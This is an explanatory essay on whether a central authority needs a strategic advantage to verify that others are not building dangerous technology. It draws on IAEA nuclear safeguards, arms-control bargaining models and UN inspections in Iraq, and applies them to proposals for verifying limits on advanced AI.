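# Whether a central authority must hold a strategic advantage to verify that others are not building dangerous technology

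## The claim, and what advantage and verification mean

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to agreed limits. Enforcement is what other parties do when they find a breach, such as withdrawing benefits, imposing sanctions or using force. Most of the world's experience of both comes from efforts to control nuclear weapons, and international inspectors have checked civil nuclear programmes for more than sixty years. Researchers who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to that experience for a model but disagree about its lessons.

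In an October 2025 forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix Choussat argued that a central authority "needs to have a strategic advantage over everyone else" to be sure that nobody is building dangerous technology. Choussat's examples were sanctions, the bombing of Iranian enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Choussat studies the geopolitics of advanced AI at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, according to AI Frontiers' author page *Felix Choussat*.

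A central authority may be a single state, a coalition or an international body, so long as it verifies or enforces on behalf of all. A strategic advantage is a lasting superiority over the inspected party. Choussat does not specify what kind of superiority, and much depends on that. If the claim holds in its broadest form, rivals of equal strength cannot reliably check each other, and any limit on a dangerous technology has to wait until one party dominates. Choussat wrote the exploratory post in two hours, gave it a question for a title and asked readers for answers.

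### The nuclear system behind the examples

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%, and weapons usually need about 90%. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%, but before the June 2025 strikes Iran held uranium enriched to 60%, as NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports.

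Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done at the low percentages. In natural uranium, there are about 138 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26. At 60% there are only two atoms of U-238 for every three of U-235, and at 90% there is one for every nine. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the separation that a bomb requires, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant still have to know how much uranium enters and leaves it, how far the operators have enriched that uranium, and whether there is an undeclared plant elsewhere.

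Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP, 2022). Safeguards are the declarations, accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to track nuclear material. In return, these states keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and the five members with recognised nuclear arsenals (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) commit to negotiating towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), Iran remains a member for now, but its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities on 12 November 2026 to study leaving.

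The IAEA is a secretariat without armed force, and its 1956 Statute bars its staff from taking instructions from any government. Where a state has accepted safeguards, inspectors are entitled to "access at all times to all places and data" relevant to the nuclear material, although individual safeguards agreements set narrower terms. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before and had drawn conclusions for 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

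The agency's own penalties are mild. Its Board of Governors may cut off agency assistance and ask for equipment back, and the General Conference, which includes all members, may suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. A state that can do without the agency's help has little to fear from either. The Board has 35 seats. Thirteen go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the General Conference elects the other 22, spreading them among regions. Technical standing does not give a state a veto, since a simple majority decides most questions.

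The stronger measure is referral, in which inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council can also become involved when inspectors have not found a bomb but cannot confirm that a programme is peaceful. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance and also found that the director general's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Council, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025). The Board voted to report Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

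Unlike the agency, the Security Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise force. But five of its fifteen members, the same five whose arsenals the NPT recognises, can each veto a resolution (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Murphy thought concrete action against Iran unlikely because two of the five, Russia and China, are Iran's allies. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, though eleven members had voted for it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

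### How the argument runs

Choussat's argument starts from the claim that some future weapons will be offence-dominant, meaning that attack is much cheaper or easier than defence, and reaches inspection only at the end. An attacker can release two engineered pandemics at once, while the defender has to be ready for both. Missile interceptors are expensive, and an enemy can get around them with faster missiles, more missiles, or a bomb in a shipping container. Even if screening synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater dealt with ordinary pathogens, they might fail against mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems could fail to recognise.

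A longer essay by Choussat, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, gives the reason to expect AI to bring such weapons within reach. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and determination, but it cultivated a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax because it lacked expertise that a capable AI system could supply. The essay concedes that nuclear weapons are different, because advice alone does not remove the physical demands of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. This difference matters for the analogy with the IAEA, whose inspectors can track a scarce material.

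The claim that defence must lose is the argument's weakest premise. Choussat writes that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and actors while the cost of offence grows linearly, but offers no derivation. A vaccine or a sensor network works against every attacker who uses the same method, so adding actors need not raise the cost of defence exponentially. The argument can still hold, because it requires only one cheap, catastrophic weapon that has no remedy.

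A commenter on the post argued that such a weapon is unlikely. Bioweapons work slowly and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, the commenter wrote, so a small group might harm the strongest powers but could not defeat them. But a weapon that kills millions without defeating an army would still give others reason to control it. The commenter also welcomed this capacity to harm, arguing that ordinary people gained political weight once a peasant with a firearm could kill a knight. That is a view about who should hold power, and it doesn't affect whether such a weapon is likely.

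If defence fails, the usual alternative is deterrence, in which a state refrains from attack because it expects devastating retaliation. Choussat holds that this breaks down as the number of actors grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a devastating weapon has a one in a thousand chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states today, the chance that somebody uses it within the year is just under 1%. With a thousand holders, it is 63%. Real actors are not identical, though. Governments with cities to lose have strong reasons for restraint, while a group that wants destruction for its own sake has none, so spread to such groups is worse than this calculation suggests.

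Choussat concludes from this that somebody must control the technology before it spreads. The cost of training an AI system of a given ability falls as algorithms improve, so the longer an authority waits, the more people it has to watch, and the more closely. Powerful systems should therefore pass through a central authority first, which would restrict their dangerous uses and release the rest. The public could still have AI that discovers drugs, for example, as long as the system could not help anyone make a bioweapon.

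The last step, that the controller must be stronger than everyone else, has much less support in the post than the steps before it. Choussat later argued more fully that an enforcer needs strategic power to prevent "extractive bargaining", in which the holder of a terrible weapon demands concessions in exchange for restraint, and to overcome any threat of retaliation that would deter it from enforcing the rules. The post uses North Korea to illustrate the difficulty. American conventional forces are far stronger than North Korea's, but Washington cannot impose its preferences there because North Korea has nuclear weapons. The example supports acting early, and also shows that a very large military advantage can lose most of its usefulness once the other side has the weapon.

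The claim is harder to apply if the central authority is a coalition of states. Choussat expects the American and Chinese governments to take over their countries' leading AI laboratories and then jointly deny the technology to others, much as Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Such a coalition might be stronger than everyone outside it, but neither partner would necessarily be stronger than the other. If neither were, they would have to check each other without the advantage that, according to the claim, verification requires, or else trust each other.

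### Three instruments and four kinds of advantage

Choussat's three examples are different kinds of thing. The IAEA verifies by collecting evidence and reporting what it finds. Sanctions penalise a policy but don't reveal what is happening inside a building. Bombing destroys equipment and can leave the outside world knowing less than before, as it did in Iran, where inspectors have not returned to the bombed enrichment plants.

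Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes the same distinction in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He favours an inspection body for AI and thinks it would need access to large computing sites and credibility with all sides. He judges that the IAEA largely has comparable access and credibility, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Agreement on the facts did not settle how to respond to them. The United States and Israel also apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder to establish by inspection than what is in a centrifuge hall.

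An advantage, too, can be of several kinds, and a party may hold one without the others.

- Military advantage is the ability to defeat another state's forces, or destroy what it has built, at a bearable cost. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran could not prevent it.
- Technological advantage is command of techniques that others cannot yet match. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, years before its rivals would hold one.
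- Intelligence advantage is the ability to learn what the other side would prefer to hide. American satellites photographed Soviet missile silos from orbit during the Cold War.
- Economic advantage is control over something that others need to buy, sell or borrow. Washington can shut a foreign bank out of payments in dollars.

The kinds of advantage sometimes overlap. Brundage argues that the supply of advanced AI chips is easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear material because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and one ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the chips. The two companies' position is both a technological and an economic advantage. Because it belongs to them, an inspecting authority could use it only with the help of the governments that regulate them.

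These distinctions split the original sentence into three claims that can be tested separately against evidence. One possible claim is that nobody can detect a hidden programme without better sensors, spies or science than the people hiding it. Choussat has since proposed a check that would need very little of this advantage. An inspector would walk through a data centre and look for the high-speed cabling that lets thousands of chips train one large model together. The inspector would only need to be let in and look around, though Choussat concedes that this check would not stop research on better algorithms.

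The claim may be about access, meaning that a central authority needs a strategic advantage to get its inspectors admitted. A state could admit inspectors because a stronger power forces it to, or because it gets something in return, such as reactor technology or the chance to inspect its rival. In the second case the inspector need not be stronger, and a state that fears attack may have reason to refuse a strong inspector that it would have admitted as an equal.

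Choussat's later reason, about bargaining and retaliation, concerns only the response to a violation. Some kind of superiority seems most necessary at this stage, since a violator is unlikely to change its mind because of a penalty it can ignore or answer in kind. The kind needed depends on the response. A trade embargo requires market power, while an air strike requires aircraft that can reach the target and leaders willing to accept the consequences. In either case, one body can gather the evidence and another can act on it.

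## How inspectors detect a hidden nuclear weapons programme

A government that wants to build a bomb in secret first needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It can take material from a civil programme that inspectors already watch, make extra material in a declared plant without reporting it, or build a separate plant that nobody outside knows about. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives inspectors the task of detecting all three. At declared plants, inspectors work much like auditors. They have to search for unreported plants, and the agency depends partly on information that others choose to give it to find them.

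### Declarations and detection goals

NPT members without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use under their control. The state lists that material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and then reports changes each month. It must also tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and send details as the design develops. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, because an unreported pipe or doorway could be used to remove material.

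The agency plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing and differs from a critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction. How soon inspectors need to notice that material is missing depends on how long a state would take to turn it into metal bomb parts, which the glossary also estimates.

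| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as a pure chemical compound | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |

About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of U-235. A little under two tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4% contains 75 kg of U-235.

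The time estimates are for a state that has already built its workshops, rehearsed with substitute metals and finished the bomb's other components, and they exclude transport and final assembly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, although the IAEA may accept a longer delay where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared activities. The goal for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, as the agency reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter described in IAEA (2025). That is longer than the one to three weeks in the table, so a fully prepared state could have its metal parts ready before inspectors who met their goal noticed the loss.

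### Balancing the books

Each plant consists of one or more accounting zones. At every stocktaking the operator measures what is there, and inspectors compare the result with what the ledger predicts. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. Accounting is harder at plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. A small gap in either direction is normal at these plants, so inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain.

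For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for measurement error is a standard deviation of 1% of the material handled. If the plant handles 1,000 kg between two stocktakings, the error is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg). To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the material unaccounted for exceeds about 23 kg, and an operator who removed 8 kg would trigger it about 6% of the time. Adding up the balances of several years helps, because random errors partly cancel while removals accumulate, but by then the state may have enough for several bombs. The error at enrichment plants is much smaller, at 0.2%.

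A more powerful inspecting authority would face the same measurement errors. Better instruments and more frequent checks of the measured stock against the records reduce these errors. Where a plant handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the rules also allow inspectors to be present continuously.

### Spot checks

An operator can hide the removal of nuclear material by leaving the emptied container on the shelf and still listing it at full weight in the ledger. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring containers. They don't have time to measure all of them, so they measure a random sample.

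The number they need follows from a short calculation. Say a store holds N containers, and the operator has emptied d of them. If inspectors check n at random, an emptied container escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is willing to accept, and solving for n gives

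n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

rounded up to a whole number. Take 100 containers that each hold 2.5 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. A diverter who wants 25 kg has to empty ten, so d = 10. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and n comes to 20.6, so inspectors check 21 containers. For a 50% chance they check seven, and for 20%, the lowest of the agency's three usual settings, three are enough. The formula is slightly cautious. Exact counting puts the chance of picking at least one emptied container at 92% with 21 checks and 53% with seven.

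A cleverer operator might take 250 g from each of the 100 containers. Every container checked would then be falsified, but a quick radiation reading may not show that a tenth of the contents is missing. The agency therefore divides its sample between many fast checks for empty containers and a few slow, precise measurements for small shortfalls. The true chance of detection is lower than the formula gives whenever an instrument can miss a falsified container.

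The operator might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors counter this by visiting both plants at once or arriving at short notice on a random date. At fuel factories, the operator regularly files records in a secure electronic mailbox, which commits it to a set of figures before it learns of an inspection.

The formula does not include the relative strength of the two sides. An inspector from a small country has the same chance of success as one from a superpower, as long as the inspected state respects the random choice and opens the container. But the number of checks needed grows with the size of the programme. A store of 1,000 such containers needs 206 checks for the same 90% chance of success.

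### Seals, cameras and swipes

Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they do not need to measure them again if they know that nobody has opened it. They put a seal on the container and check it for tampering on the next visit. Cameras record what happens between visits, and other instruments count used fuel bundles as they leave a reactor or detect radiation passing through a doorway. Many of these devices send their data straight to the IAEA, authenticated so that a state cannot substitute false readings. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

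The result is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. This record takes a long time to build and is easy to lose. In 2025, for example, the agency could no longer verify Iran's highly enriched uranium.

Swipe samples can reveal undeclared nuclear work. An inspector wipes a surface with a piece of ultraclean cotton, and a laboratory picks out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures their isotopes. If a particle of 60% enriched uranium turns up in a hall declared for 5% fuel, either somebody enriched uranium further than declared or the particle came from elsewhere. Because samples can be contaminated, inspectors work in pairs, only one touches the cloth, and they may swipe their own hands and clothing before going in. At centrifuge plants declared for 5% enrichment or less, they can enter the centrifuge halls unannounced a limited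 number of times, which lets them take swipes without learning more than necessary about secret designs.

The laboratory work needs advanced equipment, but the inspectors don't need to be technologically ahead of the people they inspect. An operator who knows how the method works and owns the same machines would still struggle to remove every particle from a working plant.

### Sites that nobody declared

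Random sampling cannot find a plant that is not on any list. Until the early 1990s the agency concentrated on material at declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme through the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had reported. Its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War forced a change. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the years before 1991 as a distinct stage in the development of safeguards.

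A comprehensive agreement already covered all of a state's nuclear material, including any it had failed to report. But on routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared plants. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, which could go ahead only if the state agreed to the access. It was therefore much easier to check that a declaration was correct than that it was complete.

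In 1993 the agency began a programme to close this gap, and in 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state decides for itself whether to sign. A state with a protocol in force tells the agency about its fuel research, its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear equipment and its exports of such equipment. It also gives inspectors wider access:

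- They may go to any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there on another inspection.
- They may visit other places to settle a question or an inconsistency in what the state has reported, and may take environmental samples at locations they choose.
- The state may restrict what they see in order to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons, as long as they can still do their job.

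The wider declarations make a secret programme harder to hide, because an enrichment plant needs uranium. If all the uranium at declared plants is accounted for, a secret plant's supply must come from an unreported mine or import, so the state has to conceal several activities instead of one. The agency's analysts map the routes a particular state could technically take to obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether it intends to, and base their checks on those routes.

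But the protocol bars inspectors from checking a state's information "mechanistically or systematically", and they generally need a specific reason to visit a location away from nuclear sites. If the state's declaration contains no inconsistency, that reason has to come from another source.

Some of the evidence inspectors use comes from public sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the IAEA's database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software searches for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day, tagged by country, facility and stage of fuel production. Analysts, each covering a set of countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries. Krawec thinks the system's strength comes from comparing this material with states' reports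 and inspectors' measurements.

The agency also buys satellite pictures, more than 2,800 in 2025 by Xinhua's count. During the Cold War only the superpowers had such images, so commercial satellites have removed part of their intelligence advantage. The pictures can show a new road, a power line or a tunnel entrance, but not what is underground. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment facility at Isfahan in Iran, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي*.

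### Tips from governments

States can tell the agency what they know about other states. According to the agency's glossary, this third-party information may include details of refused exports and "information collected through national means", a phrase that covers spying. The great majority of the agency's information comes from declarations and its own checks, but tips from states have mattered much more for secret sites.

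Foreign intelligence has helped expose several hidden nuclear projects. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the International Atomic Energy Agency only days before. In April 2008 the United States gave the agency evidence of a reactor in the Syrian desert that Israel had bombed the previous September. In North Korea in 1992 the agency's own samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium, and American satellite photographs pointed to the waste sites North Korea had hidden. Some cases come to light without foreign intelligence. South Korea, for instance, reported its own past enrichment experiments in 2004, months after its Additional Protocol came into force.

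Tips are the part of detection that best fits Choussat's claim. Somebody had to know more than the hiding state wanted known, and in most of these cases it was a government with large intelligence services. But the central authority relied on others for this advantage, and they did not need military superiority to photograph a valley or recruit an informant. Two equally strong rivals could each supply such tips about the other.

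Using intelligence from governments raises the question of whose interests the International Atomic Energy Agency serves. Iran has long argued that hostile intelligence services set the agenda for inspections there. Russia objected more broadly between 2012 and 2014, when the agency was extending its practice of tailoring its work to each state. Russia feared that outside intelligence would turn technical assessments into political judgements about which states to suspect. The agency answered that tailoring gave it no new rights. Its glossary limits the relevant factors to six, including the state's technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors, and requires an objective assessment of each.

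The IAEA's handling of particular tips is better evidence than these assurances. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had supplied them while making its case for war. Inspectors did find support for an Israeli tip about Iran. In 2018 Israel's prime minister told the UN about a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year, and the laboratory found particles of processed uranium. Israel had an obvious interest in the result, but the agency had collected the evidence itself. The wider question of undeclared material in Iran remained open, and the Board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

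Checking a tip before acting on it protects the agency against false accusations, but it helps less when no tip arrives. A government that spies mostly on its adversaries will report mostly on them, and may not report hidden work in a friendly state. The agency can look for that work using public sources and its own inspections, but it will probably have fewer leads.

### The yearly conclusion

Every year, a group of analysts for each state combines the state's reports, the inspection results and outside information. Internal committees review the analysts' findings, and the agency reports its conclusions to the Board. The strongest conclusion, which the agency calls the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw it only if the state has an Additional Protocol in force and there is no sign of undeclared work anywhere in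 the country. Otherwise, its conclusion covers only the material the state has declared. The agency says that absolute assurance is not possible.

In 2025 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on its annual statement. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138. For the other 63, which it was still evaluating, and for 32 states without a protocol, it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

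The IAEA drew no conclusion for eleven states with little or no nuclear activity, because they still use an old short form of agreement that limits what the agency can check. It stopped drawing conclusions for such states because they had been able to update the text since 2005 (IAEA, 2025). Three NPT members had no agreement in force. The five recognised nuclear powers have the lightest arrangement. The agency picks plants from a list that each of them offers, and they may withdraw material from it. The number of states under safeguards had reached 192 by July 2026 (Madden, 2026), with Guinea and Somalia joining that year (EU, 2026).

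For most states, the agency cannot yet say that nothing is hidden. An unfinished evaluation is not evidence of a secret plant, and many of these states have no reactor. In its statement, the EU calls Additional Protocols indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material.

The number of sites to inspect is growing faster than the number of inspections. By the IAEA's account, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400 sites, or about two per site. Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors spent 14,000 days in the field. If each of those is one inspector's day, fewer than 40 inspectors were at work on an average day.

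Money is also a constraint. Madden reports that Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, describes conditions as more "financially strained than ever before". Late in 2025 members owed about €135 million in overdue contributions, enough to put operations and payroll at risk, according to the website AllMind's summary of an agency statement. The European Commission and EU member states provide money and equipment through support programmes. An inspectorate can measure containers and analyse swipes without an army, but it needs a steady income, which comes from the governments it inspects.

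## Why states admit inspectors, and when the inspector's strength makes them refuse

Inspectors can measure containers and swipe surfaces only where a government lets them in. Even a government that is keeping its promises may refuse, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also sees where the radar stands, and whoever reads the report may one day want to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though military spending took up about 2.2% of world output in 2016.

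If Coe and Vaynman are right, the advantage that Choussat thinks necessary could itself keep the inspectors out.

### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, here called the monitor and the suspect, that dispute something such as territory or influence, worth a total of 1 in each period. In every period the monitor either offers the suspect a share or takes costly action, which could be war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. A suspect that accepts its share then decides whether to spend money on secret weapons work. If the work fails, the suspect can try again in the next period. If it succeeds, the new weapons become common knowledge and the monitor has to offer more from then on. Without a deal the suspect arms, and the monitor either fights or puts up with it, both of which waste the two sides' resources.

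In the simplest deal, the suspect stays unarmed in return for a bigger share, and the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites to catch cheating. Such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the present worth of something a state will receive one period later.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapons.
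- τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what one period of that work costs the suspect.
- S is the surplus, meaning the value of all periods together, 1/(1 − δ), minus what the two sides would get between them without a deal.
- W is what the suspect could expect from a conflict once it had the weapons.
- V is what it would get if the monitor caught and punished it.

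The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is what the suspect expects to lose by cheating. The surplus is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The suspect loses it if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 0.5 and W − V is 3. All periods together are worth 10, so a failure to agree wastes 5% of the total. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.22. The expected loss is 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.045 + 0.405τ. It equals the temptation when τ is 0.175/0.405, about 43%. If spies and satellites catch 20% of such work each period, the expected loss is 0.126, which is less than the temptation. The suspect would do better to cheat, and the monitor, knowing this, will not offer the deal.

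The required rate of detection is higher for weapons that the suspect can build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power. Weapons that resemble civilian technology are harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and distinctive.

Between the world wars, governments limited large warships through treaties that did not provide for inspections. The treaties, signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, capped the ships' size, total tonnage and gun calibre. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty held that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or judging the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered. Britain and the United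 States had accepted equal tonnage in battleships, so neither needed to be stronger than the other for the limits to work. The limits restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when new governments in Germany and Japan abandoned them.

The same powers never agreed on limits for armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription had men with military training in every trade, so spies could not tell in time who was cheating. Inspectors could have told, but Britain would not admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, and might have stopped believing it if inspectors had exposed the shortage. The United States feared that inspections would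 teach Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

### When the inspector can use what it sees

A suspect that admits inspectors raises τ, and with enough access it can raise τ as far as it likes. Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough detection the transparency requirement. It keeps the same form when there are inspectors. But if inspectors also learn things that would help the monitor in a war, the monitor can expect more from fighting and the suspect less. The deal then has to meet a security requirement too:

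1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor could expect from attacking while the suspect is still open to inspection. C is what the suspect could expect if it expelled the inspectors, tried to arm and failed. The left-hand side adds what each side could gain by breaking the deal to the 1 that they have already divided in the current period. If the sum exceeds 1/(1 − δ), which is everything there is to share, no division can satisfy both sides.

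To extend the earlier example, suppose that in a war the monitor would expect 8.5 of the total of 10, an unarmed suspect 1, and an armed suspect 4. These figures fit the values of S and W − V used above. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, the left-hand side is 9.77 and a deal is possible. If they shift 0.2 of the expected outcome from the suspect to the monitor, the left-hand side is 9.95. A deal can still hold, but the detection rate it needs rises from 43% to 48%. If they shift 0.3, the left-hand side is 10.04, and no deal can hold even if the inspectors catch every violation.

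The monitor's strength before any inspection hardly matters in this calculation. If the suspect's prospects in war were worse by some amount, whether or not it is armed, and the monitor's were better by the same amount, neither requirement would change, provided that the monitor would still fight without a deal. The obstacle to a deal is the extra advantage the monitor gains from inspection. In practice, though, the monitor's strength affects the size of that advantage. The location of a president's bunker is much more useful to a country with cruise missiles than to one without them.

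Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing the monitor could exploit, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because a government could let in as many inspectors as the deal required. They also prove, in the online appendix, that a state will keep inspectors out even when everyone already knows it is arming, because opening up would only weaken it in a conflict. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a government is hiding weapons, though the United States treated Iraq's refusals as evidence of this.

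### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council then adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter 7 of the UN Charter, which allows it to authorise force. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that the Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq and tied sanctions relief to disarmament. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein expected a few visits and then a certificate of compliance, as with the IAEA's inspections before the war.

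The inspections went much further than that. UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant. It had also uncovered work on the nerve agent VX that Iraq had not declared. A British minister told Parliament that 817 of 819 long-range missiles had been accounted for (Hansard, 1997). The Project on Defense Alternatives lists 16 buildings connected with nuclear weapons among the other things that UNSCOM and the IAEA destroyed.

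Iraq lied to the inspectors throughout the early years, denying for four years that it had ever had a biological weapons programme, as the Arms Control Association recounts. Much of what it had concealed came out only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel. Iraq also made its own innocence hard to prove by secretly blowing up and burying many weapons in 1991. In a 1997 letter to the Security Council, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes, Iraq said it had kept no records because it had not foreseen having to prove the destruction. UNSCOM could see that the accounts did not balance, but could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed the missing weapons or hidden them.

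Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the monitor never receives a false alarm. They accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because even an honest state might be punished.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. UNSCOM's monitoring relied on cameras, which eventually covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, they began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

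The technicians who built the relays were American intelligence operatives. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, revealed that they had hidden antennas inside the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. UNSCOM had not agreed to this and got nothing from it. The messages concerned ordinary troops, so they were useful to American war planners but almost useless for finding banned weapons. Officials in Washington had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections, but went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely.

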